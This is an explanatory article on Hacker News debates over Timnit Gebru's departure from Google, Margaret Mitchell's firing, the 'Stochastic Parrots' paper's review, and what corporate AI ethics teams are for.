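# Hacker News on Timnit Gebru's Exit from Google, Corporate Ethics Teams, and AI Ethics versus AI Safety

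## What happened at Google, and where on Hacker News was it discussed?

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led the Ethical AI team in Google's research division, left the company after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. In February 2021 Google fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell. The departures set off a wide argument about whether a company can employ people to criticise its own technology. Part of it took place on Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site run by the startup investor Y Combinator, mainly for programmers and people in technology companies. Its users debated the case while it was in the news and again in 2025 and 2026.

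Gebru and Mitchell worked in AI ethics, which deals with harms such as bias, labour exploitation, environmental damage and concentrated power, mostly from systems already in use. AI safety, a neighbouring field, aims to keep increasingly capable AI systems under control and prevent severe or catastrophic harm. Some of the later comments discuss how the two fields relate.

### The team and its paper

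Mitchell formed the Ethical AI team in late 2017, and Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. Gebru was already well known for her work with Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, showing that commercial software for detecting the gender of faces was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) gives the fullest dated account of both departures. It describes a group of about a dozen people who mainly did research but also worked on products. They got Gmail's suggested replies changed after noticing that the feature defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. They also helped persuade Google to limit a face-recognition service to public figures and to vetted media customers, which left revenue to competitors.

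In September 2020 the two leaders learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models and that nobody from their team had been invited. That month Gebru asked Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of such models. Bender had not, and they decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three more colleagues. That made seven authors, but the published version names only four, according to the citation in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*. They called the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that strings words together by statistical likelihood, without reference to meaning.

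The paper is a survey with 128 references and no new experiments. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* sets out four risks described in the draft. The first is environmental and financial cost. The authors drew on a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and collaborators, who estimated that training one model with an automated design search, an unusually compute-intensive procedure, would emit about 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, roughly the lifetime output of five American cars. Their estimate for a version of BERT, the model behind Google's search engine, was less than 1/400 of that, at 1,438 pounds, or nearly the emissions of a round-trip flight between New York and San Francisco. The authors argued that these costs favour wealthy organisations, while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest. The second risk is in the training data, because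 text scraped from the internet contains racist and sexist language, under-represents people with less internet access, and is too plentiful for anyone to document or audit. The third is misdirected research effort, because work on ever larger models draws people away from systems that might achieve understanding or do well with smaller, curated datasets. The fourth is that fluent text from a system that does not understand language can easily fool people. It could be used to spread misinformation, and it can mislead by accident, as when Facebook mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" and he was arrested.

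### Gebru's exit

Google reviews its employees' papers before they go to a conference or journal, a step that staff call publication approval. *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, in the newsletter Platformer, prints in full two emails about what happened at this step. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, though Google requires two weeks for review, and that it went to the conference before reviewers had responded. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it, had sent it to more than 30 researchers for feedback, and in two months had heard nothing from those staff except requests for updates. These accounts are compatible, because Gebru told the staff that a paper was coming, while Dean's complaint was about when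 reviewers got the text. Neither email gives the date of submission.

Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that on Thursday 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, called a video meeting at short notice and told her the paper had to be retracted. According to Simonite, Kacholia offered the alternative of removing the names of Gebru and several members of her team. The deadline was 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia then gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's supposed flaws and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. By Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, it contained complaints that the paper handled topics "casually" and was too bleak, and a claim that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls, but no specific edits.

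Gebru sent a six-page reply on the 27th asking how she might revise the paper. On Monday 30 November, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had either withdrawn it or removed the names.

The next day Gebru sent two emails. In one, she offered Kacholia to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave once she had made sure her team would not be too destabilised. The other email went to a mailing list for women and allies in Google Brain, the AI lab that housed her team. In it she described the order to retract, accused the company of silencing marginalised voices, and told colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference", referring to internal papers on diversity. She suggested they work on holding leaders accountable and finding outside pressure,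 and gave the Congressional Black Caucus as an example of a body that had got results.

On the evening of Wednesday 2 December, Kacholia rejected the conditions. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects", and that parts of the mailing-list email were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager. Gebru tweeted that Google had fired her, but Google has maintained that she resigned.

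Dean emailed staff on Thursday morning. He wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it left out newer research on making large models more efficient and reducing their bias. He described Gebru's conditions as a demand to know every person he and Kacholia had consulted and their exact feedback, and said that Google accepted her decision to resign. He also asked staff not to stop work on diversity programmes.

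His objection to the paper looks like a weak reason for withdrawing it. MIT Technology Review found that the draft did mention several efforts of both kinds and argued that they were not enough. AI researchers told Simonite that complaints about citations normally lead to a revision, and the conference's reviewers later accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021. None of this establishes the real motive, and Simonite could not determine who had decided to stop the paper or why. Gebru and others believed that Google wanted to suppress criticism of a technology with commercial potential, while some suspected a turf battle with other internal groups working on responsible AI. Google said it withheld the written feedback because managers feared Gebru would spread it around the company.

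Within days of Gebru's exit, MIT Technology Review reported that more than 1,400 people at Google and 1,900 others had signed a protest letter. By 15 December, according to the same magazine, those counts had risen to over 2,600 and 4,300. *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (Kahn, 2021) later put the total at close to 6,000, including 2,700 employees. That total is lower than December's and is probably a mistake.

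Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised an investigation. In a staff email quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), he wrote that Google had to accept responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman had "left Google unhappily". Gebru replied that he was sorry for how things had played out, not for what the company had done. About two weeks after her exit, the rest of her team asked Pichai for an apology, her reinstatement and Kacholia's reassignment.

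### Mitchell's firing

Mitchell, who stayed on, blamed racism and sexism at Google for Gebru's exit and criticised the company in public. She also wrote a script to search her corporate email for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory. On 19 January 2021 Google locked her account. It told VentureBeat that its systems lock accounts automatically when they detect a risk, and that hers had "exfiltrated thousands of files and shared them with multiple external accounts". The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees had launched that month, said it was concerned that the company was retaliating against Mitchell, a member, for her activism.

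Google fired Mitchell a month later, on Friday 19 February. It said an investigation had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, and that she had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). In a tweet included in Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), Mitchell wrote that Gebru's firing had traumatised the team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma". Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Here too both sides could be right about the facts, because an automated search for evidence of discrimination may well collect business documents and colleagues' data. The public record does not show what the files contained or who received them.

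That same day Pichai told staff that Dean had acknowledged Google should have handled Gebru's case "with more sensitivity". Google also said it would begin grading executives on workforce diversity goals. Days earlier it had put its responsible-AI teams, including what remained of Ethical AI, under Marian Croak, one of its most senior Black executives.

### How Hacker News works

Any registered user can submit a link. Other users can upvote it, and each upvote adds a point. Software ranks the front page by a mix of points and age, so even popular links sink within a day or so. A link and its comments make up a thread. Each reply is indented below the comment it answers, and an argument between two people can run many levels deep. Users can also upvote comments, and those who have earned enough points can downvote them. A comment with a low enough score fades to grey and becomes hard to read.

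Users can also flag a submission or comment that they think breaks the site's rules. Enough flags push a submission down the rankings or hide a comment from most readers. Paid moderators can do the same, or overrule the flags. The software also demotes heated threads, so a thread on a subject like Gebru's exit can drop off the front page even while many people want to discuss it.

Hacker News shows a submission's points to everyone, but it shows a comment's score only to the person who wrote it. Other readers can see which comments rank higher, and that others disliked a comment if it is grey, but not how many upvotes a comment has. Position is only a rough guide to votes, since a comment's age also affects it. People who read without voting or commenting leave no visible record.

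In *HN*, an affectionate collection of good comments from the site, the programmer Dan Luu writes that on any topic he knows well, the vast majority of comments are clearly wrong, and often gratuitously mean. He still knows of no public forum with better technical commentary, and finds that a well-informed comment, if there is one, usually rises to the top. But he is talking about technical subjects, and there is less reason to expect voting to have that effect when people are discussing what happened in a personnel dispute at someone else's company.

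### The threads

Hacker News numbers its posts in sequence, so a thread's number identifies it and shows roughly when it was posted. Most of the discussion is in four threads, which survive in copies of varying quality.

Thread 25307167, from December 2020, is about Dean's account of Gebru's exit, and one commenter there links to an earlier thread, 25292386. The next thread, *Is Google's AI research about to implode?*, discusses an article by David Sumpter, a university professor who defended it in the comments. The copy of this thread has no date, but commenters refer to two fired researchers, which puts it after 19 February 2021. Thread 44823094 dates from August 2025. The latest thread is *The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true*, on a post that makes the same claim and was submitted by the user thdr. Latent Space (2026) lists the same title on the front page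 on 4 June 2026. None of the four threads described here deals specifically with Mitchell's lockout or firing, but the one on Sumpter's article comes closest.

| Thread | Date | Title or subject | Points and comments | Condition of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25307167 | December 2020 | Jeff Dean's account | Missing | No usernames, and no nesting to show who answers whom |
| 26235754 | Early 2021, after 19 February | "Is Google's AI research about to implode?" | Missing | Usernames present; three deleted comments appear as blanks |
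| 44823094 | August 2025 | AI ethics and AI safety | Missing | No usernames |
| 48400213 | 4 June 2026 | "The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true" | 88 points and 79 comments after three hours | Usernames present; saved while people were still commenting; two flagged comments hidden |

The comments lack usernames, so ten similar remarks may come from ten people or from two. The June 2026 copy contains only the first hours of a thread, and in two places it includes a reply to a flagged comment but not the comment itself.

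In December 2020, commenters could read Gebru's mailing-list email and Dean's reply, but they knew her conditions only from Dean's paraphrase, and few people outside the field had seen the paper. The paper had been public for five years by June 2026, but one commenter still argued against the linked post's summary of it rather than the paper, as another user pointed out. The summary is organised differently from the paper.

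## What did commenters argue about in December 2020?

Dean posted his email to staff online, and Hacker News users discussed it in thread 25307167. One commenter separated three questions: whether Google had treated the paper reasonably in its internal review, whether it was reasonable to end Gebru's employment after her email to the mailing list, and whether she resigned or Google fired her. The commenter thought the third was by far the least interesting, because the answer would not show whether Google had behaved well, and complained that everyone was discussing it.

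### The internal review

Dean wrote in his public statement that Google aims to make its internal reviews as rigorous as those of peer-reviewed journals. A commenter who claimed to have worked at Google AI wrote that they had never heard of anyone there using publication approval to judge scientific rigour. They said approval was an afterthought that their team usually got hours before a deadline, and that the team left it to conferences and journals to weed out bad papers. They also wrote that Google had not used the process to silence "uncomfortable minority viewpoints" until then.

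Other commenters argued that a company may set its own standards for work published under its name. One said that a sloppy paper on an obscure mathematical technique would do Google little harm, while a sloppy paper accusing Google of unethical conduct would be a real problem, but admitted having no idea whether this paper was sloppy. Another pointed out that journals vary in quality, so it is easier to check every paper before submission than to keep track of which journals to trust. Someone else guessed that the paper used confidential data that made Google look bad and left out confidential data that made the company look good. That guess does not fit the paper, which was a survey of earlier studies. The paper also did not single out Google. According to Simonite, it mentioned Google's BERT model more than a dozen times, but it also discussed GPT-3, a model from Google's competitor OpenAI.

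Outside evidence mostly supports the former employee's account of ordinary practice. Eight current and former employees told Dave and Dastin, reporters at Reuters, that the standard review looks for pitfalls such as the disclosure of trade secrets. But Google had also added a round of review for "sensitive topics". Three current employees said it began in June 2020, so anyone who left before then would not have gone through it. Papers on AI ethics were harder to publish even before that. Simonite reports that internal debate delayed Google's first paper on fairness in machine learning for months, and that Mitchell had rounds of meetings with lawyers over her first publication there, on making smile detection work across races and genders. The former employee may have had an easier experience because of the kind of paper their team wrote.

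Commenters also argued over how much warning Google had. Dean said it had one day. When somebody cited Gebru's statement that she had notified the public relations and policy staff two months ahead, a reader replied that this would make it "a completely different situation" and asked whether anyone could verify it. In tweets that a commenter pasted into the thread, Gebru wrote that she had given notice on 18 September, before she and her co-authors started writing. Vice reported that she submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and that Google approved it a day later. Dean's and Gebru's figures are therefore both about right, and Google had had the text for six weeks when Kacholia ordered the retraction.

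One commenter asked whether the approval had been final or conditional, and whether Google normally demanded a retraction after approving a paper. Another assumed that someone had skipped the proper review to meet the deadline, and thought the authors should then expect to withdraw the paper and submit it elsewhere. This commenter considered that no great hardship because conferences were all online.

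Dean and Gebru also disagreed about the rule. Dean said two weeks, but Gebru quoted the company's internal website as telling researchers to start at least one week before any deadline, and otherwise to "do what makes sense". One day is too short under either version. But the employee group Google Walkout for Real Change wrote in a public letter, described by Vice, that most approvals came right before the deadline and 41 percent came after it. The group was campaigning for Gebru, and outsiders cannot check its data, though the figure is consistent with what the former employee remembered. If the figure is right, lateness does not explain why Google treated this paper differently.

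Several commenters could not see why Google wanted the paper withdrawn. One asked why Dean, if his complaint was that it left out recent work, had not told the authors to add it, since reviewers often ask for extra citations. One reply was that executives wanted the paper gone and needed something resembling legal cover. Others took Dean's objection more seriously. They argued that recent work might force the authors to redo their analysis as well as add citations, and that little of the paper might remain if newer methods had already dealt with most of the problems it raised. One of them added that the paper might equally well survive with corrections, and that nobody could tell without reading it.

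In a December interview with MIT Technology Review, Gebru recalled that Google had watered down earlier research by objecting to particular wording, and said she had thought it might do so again. She asked whether the feedback meant adding or removing a section, but Kacholia did not say in her reply. Gebru was already planning revisions. The authors had sought comments from people who built large language models, people who used them, specialists in their biases and people likely to disagree with the paper, and had a document full of responses to work through. Simonite adds that the complaint about energy use concerned one of the paper's eight sections. Amending that section was an ordinary option, and Dean did not explain in his email why he and Kacholia had not chosen it.

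The argument over the reviewers' names is harder to settle in Gebru's favour. A commenter who had published in physics and database research said that in peer review there, authors receive all the comments in writing, with a summary of what has to change, and can reply in detail and get further comments on later drafts. The commenter thought hearing a manager read out a confidential document was nothing like that, and would also have demanded to know who was responsible. But authors do not normally learn their peer reviewers' names, so the comparison supports Gebru's complaint about the lack of written comments and dialogue but does little to support her request to know who had reviewed the paper.

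Commenters who sided with Google suspected that the reviewers had given feedback only on a promise of anonymity. One thought this would explain why Bengio could not hand over the document, since Gebru might have recognized the writer from the phrasing. Others predicted that she would turn her Twitter followers on the reviewers. When someone claimed that naming the reviewers would have been illegal, another commenter replied that it would almost certainly have been legal, and that there was no sign the reviewers had asked for confidentiality. Google later explained that managers feared Gebru would spread the feedback, which does not involve a promise to anyone. "This is not peer review," Gebru told MIT Technology Review, because these were senior people whom Google had somehow given the power to shut down research. Anonymity in peer review protects people who advise an editor, and it is harder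 to justify for people who can stop a colleague's paper.

### The email to colleagues

Some commenters thought the mailing-list email justified dismissal by itself. One summarised it as telling fellow employees to stop working, and another said it called for work refusal, which would lose anyone goodwill at any company. Gebru had told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity and to press for change in other ways. Dean's summary, that she was telling people to stop work on diversity programmes, was broader than her words, and the commenters' versions were broader still. One user immediately objected to the claim that she had told employees to stop working, calling it little more than gossip unless the person who made it could point to a specific passage.

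Others read the email as encouragement to talk to Congress, at a time when its committees were regularly questioning technology executives. The email mentioned Congress only by giving the Congressional Black Caucus as an example. Still, one commenter who defended her on the diversity documents thought this passage had alarmed Google's lawyers, reasoning that executives who wanted to keep her could have overlooked an angry tone. Kacholia objected to "certain aspects" of the email without naming them, so this theory remains a guess.

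Gebru had also mentioned in her email that she and a colleague had hired lawyers who threatened to sue Google. Some commenters took this as a sign that she was a legal danger to the company. Simonite describes what appears to be the same episode, with background that commenters could not have learned from the email. Gebru and another woman had warned Dean that a male researcher had previously been accused of sexual harassment. After the man left Google, his lawyers accused the two women of defaming him. Google's lawyers advised the women to hire their own counsel, who then warned the company that it had a duty to represent its employees.

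A commenter with management experience made a better case for letting her go. They argued that giving in to an ultimatum shows everyone that threatening to quit works, and that someone ready to leave will rarely be happy again after winning one decision. The commenter made an exception for managers who realise they were wrong from the start. But that exception covers most of the dispute, since Gebru's defenders thought Google was wrong about the review.

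Another commenter thought a good manager makes allowances for what people write in frustration and gives a valued employee a way to back down. Others asked why Google could not have waited until Gebru returned from holiday. Simonite found that even some people at Google who considered her behaviour unbecoming of a corporate researcher saw the company's response as ham-handed.

### Resignation or firing

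Some commenters called it a resignation because Gebru said she would leave unless Google met her conditions, and Google declined. They saw nothing odd in her quick exit. They wrote that two weeks' notice is a convention, and that companies often show people out the day they give notice, especially if they are unhappy. One had cleared his desk of valuables the night before giving notice, in case he was shown out immediately. Another commenter imagined a manager accepting such a resignation with immediate effect, and explained in brackets that this meant "you're fired".

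Their opponents replied that when an employer refuses an ultimatum, the employee normally then decides whether to carry out the threat. Gebru never got to make that decision. She had proposed to discuss an end date, and Google ended her employment at once, citing her conduct as a manager.

A longer version of this argument is on the page that collects _wwz4's comments and the replies to them. It begins with someone who had heard of the case only minutes earlier arguing that if you offer to resign and the company accepts without honouring your schedule, you have largely ended your own employment, and that Gebru's claim of being "immediately fired" was dishonest. Someone replied that if you say what you will do under some condition, it is still up to you to do it. Another commenter argued that once both sides want to part, either can choose an earlier date but neither can insist on a later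 one.

Commenters then debated an analogy with a person who threatens to jump but is pushed by somebody else. Its point was that the threat does not turn the push into a jump. Critics found this too contorted, because employment has recognised procedures such as resignation, and because a threat of death overrides every other consideration. A defender moved the scene to the edge of a swimming pool, where no one's life is at stake but it still matters who decides. One critic countered that if someone says they will quit their job if you eat dinner, you eat dinner and let them quit. Another commenter replied that Google had fired the person before eating dinner.

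The pool version correctly shows that a threat to leave and a decision to leave are different acts, even if the outcome is the same. The critics' best point is that the difference matters little when both sides want to part, and one critic asked why anyone cared. Another participant answered that people were really arguing about whom to believe. Those who said Gebru had resigned took her claim that she was fired as evidence that she was seeking publicity, and those who said Google had fired her took the company's wording as evidence that it was dishonest.

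None of the commenters had read the email in which Gebru set out her conditions. When one asked for a link, another replied that the email existed and that a search would probably find it. Someone searched and found only the mailing-list email that Platformer had published, which contained no ultimatum or time frame. This person suspected that others had read that email and were pretending to have seen the one with the conditions. A user who had followed the story closely said that, as far as they knew, nobody had made the conditions email public.

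The two sides have given fairly consistent accounts of that email. Dean quoted Gebru as offering to "work on an end date". The Next Web (2020) reported that Gebru acknowledged the conditions and her offer to "work on a last date", and MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she had asked to negotiate that date after her holiday. Mitchell, who had received a copy, tweeted on 8 December that the email did not mention resignation, and her team began using the word "resignated". Vice reported that Bengio, Gebru's manager, was unaware of any resignation.

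One participant in the _wwz4 exchange tried to settle the matter by linking to a ruling, but the ruling is narrower than their summary, "You can't choose the date of an employee's resignation." In the California Unemployment Insurance Appeals Board's *Precedent Benefit Decision No. P-B-39*, from March 1969, a bookkeeper gave notice in late October that she would leave on 15 November. Her employer let her work only until 31 October and paid her nothing for November. The board held that the employer had discharged her. It contrasted an earlier case in which an employer also ended the work early but kept paying until the chosen date, which counted as a voluntary departure because the worker had lost nothing.

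The answer therefore depends on whether Google paid Gebru after 2 December, which nobody in the exchange knew. A commenter in thread 25307167 bet that she was still formally employed for two weeks, just without a laptop. Vice also overstated the law when it applied the rule to Gebru without mentioning wages. The rule it described covers workers who give a leaving date, but the accounts of her email mention only a date still to be agreed.

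Both cases concern unemployment benefits, and the rules for those benefits partly support each side. The California Employment Development Department's *Voluntary Quit VQ 135*, which sets out how to classify such exits, says that an employee who resigns effective when the employer finds a replacement has quit, even though the employer controls the timing. That helps Google a little, but such an employee has already resigned, whereas Gebru had only said what she would do if Google refused her conditions. The same guidance says that employees "constructively" quit if they knowingly leave an employer no reasonable alternative to discharging them. An ultimatum may not meet that test. Jacobson's *California Decision Clarifies Eligibility for Unemployment* describes a case in which an employer fired a woman over written demands for documents, which it considered unreasonable, and argued that she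 had constructively quit. The court held that she could still receive benefits. Google also had an obvious alternative to discharging Gebru, which was to refuse her conditions and agree on a leaving date.

"Fired" seems the better word for ordinary purposes, because Google rejected Gebru's terms, chose the date without her and cited her conduct as a reason for acting quickly. But given her conditions, she would probably have left before long, and it is misleading to call the case a firing without mentioning her offer to leave. Commenters were still arguing about this in June 2026, under the post that thdr submitted.

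### Activism, race and prior opinions

One commenter predicted that most people would choose a side based more on what they already thought of Gebru and Dean than on what had happened to this paper, and admitted to doing so too, as a fan of some of Gebru's earlier work. Plenty in the thread supports this prediction. Dean was a hero to many programmers for helping build MapReduce, Google's system for processing data across many machines, and one digression is about how original MapReduce was. Some of his admirers were baffled because the statement seemed beneath him, and others were sad to see him lending his credibility to public relations.

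Commenters often expressed hostility to Gebru as hostility to activists in general. They used labels such as "woke" and "SJW" (short for "social justice warrior", a derogatory term for progressive activists), and some treated the case as another example of activists bullying an employer. One hoped companies would stop hiring such people, and another thought companies were almost certainly screening them out already. A commenter cited Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that had recently parted with its own internal activists and was doing fine, as proof that companies can ignore outrage on social media.

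The main evidence Gebru's critics cited against her was a dispute in June 2020 with Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, over whether bias in AI systems comes mainly from their training data. They accused her of setting a mob on him, extracting an apology and then refusing his offer of a serious discussion. LeCun left Twitter at about that time. The dispute also came up as a reason to keep the reviewers anonymous, and one commenter used it to argue that Google could not simply publish the paper and let academics criticise it, because Gebru's side would call any disagreement racist. In January 2021, after Google had locked Mitchell's account, a commenter repeated the accusation about LeCun in an exchange preserved on the page of the user Zarath, and added that Gebru had hidden her ultimatum. By then she had publicly acknowledged her conditions. Others in the exchange replied that Google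 no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt.

Simonite's reporting partly supports the critics' complaints about Gebru's manner. A Google researcher told him that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and recalled a heated argument in the summer of 2020 on a mailing list for new AI papers. After a colleague praised a new text-generation system, Gebru posted a warning about racist and sexist output, then criticised people who carried on without mentioning it. According to the researcher, some colleagues avoided her or certain technical topics for fear of being drawn into arguments about race and gender. Gebru did not deny that the argument became heated, but said it had forced people to pay attention to what women at Google were experiencing.

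Fewer commenters discussed whether Gebru's race and gender had affected how Google treated her. One doubted that a man who sent the same ultimatum would have met the same response, but admitted this was a hunch. Another could not believe that someone like Dean, who wanted to work on technology all day, had a vendetta against Black women who publish papers. That reply misses the point a little, since unequal treatment does not require a vendetta. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that when she was about to become a manager, Bengio had to pass on a question from others about whether she knew that Google could fire her. She said she asked everyone else who had become a manager at her level, and none had been asked this. Her account is closer to evidence than anything in the thread, though it is hers alone and concerns an earlier decision.

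Some commenters changed their minds. One began with sympathy for Gebru and came to "completely the opposite view" after reading more, persuaded that Google had only wanted the authors to take newer research into account. Another had sided with her before learning of her conditions, and felt duped. Others moved the opposite way. One had thought badly of her until people in the thread explained how unusual it was for Google to block a paper on academic grounds. Another decided that Google was in the wrong but still disliked her politics, which they thought weakened a strong complaint about intellectual integrity. A third had waited to hear Google's side, but after reading Dean's statement said that if this was the best the company could do, they were tempted to believe Gebru.

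## After Margaret Mitchell's firing, what did commenters think corporate ethics teams were for?

None of the four threads is about Mitchell's firing. Thread 26235754 began soon after it, under an article in which the mathematician David Sumpter asked whether Google's AI research was about to implode. Commenters mostly discussed Mitchell and Gebru as a pair. A user called tinyhouse said both had gone against their company and attacked it in public, and another user suggested that Google was clearing out activists who used ethics research to push a political agenda. Neither user mentioned Google's stated reason for firing Mitchell, though it would have helped their case, and no one in the thread discussed the files Google accused her of taking.

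Commenters came closest to Mitchell's side of the story when they argued about what counts as evidence of discrimination. Sumpter had written that anyone could see the institutional sexism and racism in Gebru's firing. One commenter asked where it was and called the claim casual libel. Another said such bias shows up more in statistics than in anecdotes. To judge a single case, they wanted concrete complaints, not posts from internal forums. A reply called those posts some of the most revealing evidence about a company's culture. The second commenter thought them too subjective, since a colleague who seems to be ignoring your post may have started typing before you sent it.

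Mitchell was searching her email for roughly this kind of evidence. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2021) that she wanted examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru. The sceptic's warning applies to any messages a script pulls out of context, but Mitchell's own notes on particular incidents seem closer to the concrete complaints the sceptic wanted. Even good evidence of discrimination would not rebut Google's charge that she had removed colleagues' private data.

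Outside Hacker News, a Google employee was more suspicious in *Google's Ethical AI team and AI Safety*, posted the day of the firing. The employee wrote that nobody had explained the firing, even to Mitchell's own team, beyond a remark about a reorganisation. The employee's own team had gone through at least four reorganisations without anyone losing their job. Google gave the press its reasons that same day, so the employee probably had not seen them yet.

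### What a company gets from an ethics team

tinyhouse called AI ethics an esoteric academic field and claimed that nobody inside Google cared that Gebru and Mitchell had left. Someone replied that it was really a public relations field. Another commenter had been reading *Bullshit Jobs*, the anthropologist David Graeber's book about work that serves no purpose, and thought AI ethics research was another example. In this commenter's view, researchers recycle the same conclusions through hundreds of papers, while universities and Twitter followers treat them as world authorities. In December 2020, a commenter had similarly said that Google's ethics department looked like a rubber stamp.

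These complaints do not describe Gebru and Mitchell very well. They lost their jobs after criticising Google, which is not how a rubber stamp behaves. According to Engadget's *What's going on at Google AI?*, their team had also objected to what it saw as censorship of papers that criticised Google's biggest and most lucrative AI projects. The public relations theory works better as a guess about why Google paid for the team, since a company can hire sincere critics to improve its image.

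One commenter thought managers were unconcerned because the research had no connection to profit, and would stay unconcerned unless the unrest spread to the rest of the company. But the research was connected to profit. The New Republic reported that the team's work contributed to several products, including a tool for reducing bias in machine-learning models and a face-recognition app for celebrities. Some of the team's advice also affected profit by costing Google money, as with the limits on face recognition.

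Managers were also more concerned than these commenters supposed. The National reported that at a staff meeting after Mitchell's firing, Dean took "some responsibility" for the break in trust with researchers and acknowledged that the Ethical AI team felt aggrieved. Thousands of employees had by then signed the protest letter about Gebru, so many people at Google cared about at least her departure.

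The best commercial defence of ethics research came from a user who called it long-term protection for profits. They argued that Google would face lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation if it sold services that unfairly favoured or harmed certain groups. This also answers tinyhouse, who tried to show that the field had no commercial value by asking whether any venture capitalists were investing in AI ethics startups. Ethics research can protect a company's profits without attracting venture capital, just as companies need lawyers even though investors fund few startups for their legal departments.

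Another commenter expected the market to deal with bias without much help, because a biased system will not give its owner the results they need. That may happen when the errors harm the owner, but it is less likely when they harm people other than the customer. For example, commercial pressure had not fixed the face-analysis software that Gebru and Buolamwini tested.

Another commenter defended the research because it gives Google a credible voice in public debate and with legislators. This is close to the public relations theory, except that the commenter offered it as a reason to value the work. But the research can only lend Google credibility if outsiders believe that its authors are free to publish unwelcome findings. Google damaged that credibility when it ordered a critical paper withdrawn and then lost both leaders of the team. Protection from lawsuits depends less on outside trust,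 since a team can warn managers about a faulty product in private. An executive who wanted only that protection could reasonably keep the team and stop it publishing, which is a weakness in the lawsuit argument for anyone who wants the public to hear the warnings.

In a separate, undated online discussion that also touches on OpenAI, a commenter raised a practical objection that nobody made in this thread. They argued that a small central team can help managers set standards but cannot be responsible for reducing risks in everyone else's work. Such a team either goes too far or feels ignored, they wrote, as happens in security and compliance. The Ethical AI team's record partly fits this. It got specific products changed, but nobody invited it to the September 2020 meeting on the future of large language models.

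### "Whose ethics?"

One commenter said they ask whose ethics is meant whenever people talk about ethics and AI. They worried that a company could build one group's views into services used worldwide. For example, a comment filter might block the claim that one group is inferior but allow the same claim about another. Nobody would have to win the argument, because readers would never see the blocked comments.

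This is a reasonable worry, and it does not go away if a company has no ethics team. Someone still chooses the training data, the filters and the default settings. Gmail's default of "he" for an engineer was already such a choice, even if nobody had made it deliberately. "Stochastic Parrots" raised a version of the same question in discussing whose language ends up in text scraped from the internet. Another user in the thread doubted that a neutral view of the data could exist.

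The commenter then asked what would happen if AI produced answers that people did not like. Being of Irish descent, they gave the example of an AI system finding that the Irish had a genetic tendency towards alcoholism. They predicted that developers would keep sending the system back until it gave the answer they wanted, and that this would create jobs for people with axes to grind. But the example assumes that the system's finding is true. A language model trained on internet text might make the same statement because the text contained many jokes about Irish drinking. Somebody has to work out which it is before anyone can accuse the developers of suppressing the truth, and testing for that is a large part of bias researchers' work.

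### Must a paper on risks also offer remedies?

A user quoted Dean's public statement that highlighting risks without pointing out ways to understand and mitigate them "misses the mark". Someone asked whether this was too much to expect, since a researcher who finds a problem may not know how to fix it. Others agreed, and one suggested that papers have a section on future research for this purpose.

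A critic of the paper replied that people had known for years about the problems it described and that many papers already explored ways to mitigate them. The critic argued that a paper that identifies no new problem and proposes no solution should not be a paper. The user mlthoughts2018 defended Dean's demand in this paper's case, arguing that its complaints were so weak that only a proposed remedy would show what the authors wanted. The user objected to comparing the energy used to train GPT with car trips, and to expecting language researchers to keep up with activists' changing vocabulary. They also named remedies that the paper could have discussed. Developers could train a large model once and adapt it for many tasks, which would reduce total energy use. Researchers could also register which text collection they used and when they gathered it, so that others could reproduce their work.

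Dean was asking for less than some of his critics assumed. Authors can mention other people's methods without inventing any, so the fact that they might not know how to solve the problem themselves is a poor excuse for leaving those methods out. But authors can add missing methods in a revision, and the draft already mentioned some. One commenter thought the real problem was that Google had raised its standards later than normal. The dates support this, since Google objected only after approving the paper.

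"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does offer remedies in its published form. Its abstract recommends weighing environmental and financial costs first, investing in curating and documenting datasets, checking before development how a project fits its goals and the values of the people it affects, and pursuing research directions other than ever larger models. The advice on documentation is close to what mlthoughts2018 said the paper should have proposed. Google's reviewers read an earlier draft, so it is unclear from the published abstract how much of this Dean had seen.

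Mlthoughts2018 was also mistaken about the cars. The comparison in the draft came from Strubell's estimate for an automated design search, not for GPT. The commenter's point about reuse is better, because one training run can serve a huge number of people, and the total energy for the run is a poor guide to the energy each use takes. The saving shrinks if companies keep replacing their models with larger ones, which is the trend that worried the authors.

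The charge that the paper lacked novelty is partly fair. Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, also noted that it repeated earlier points in some important respects. But it was a survey, and requiring a new problem or a new solution would exclude most surveys. If the paper told people what they already knew, it is also harder to explain why Google needed to stop it. A Language Log post remarked on how unnecessary the whole affair seemed.

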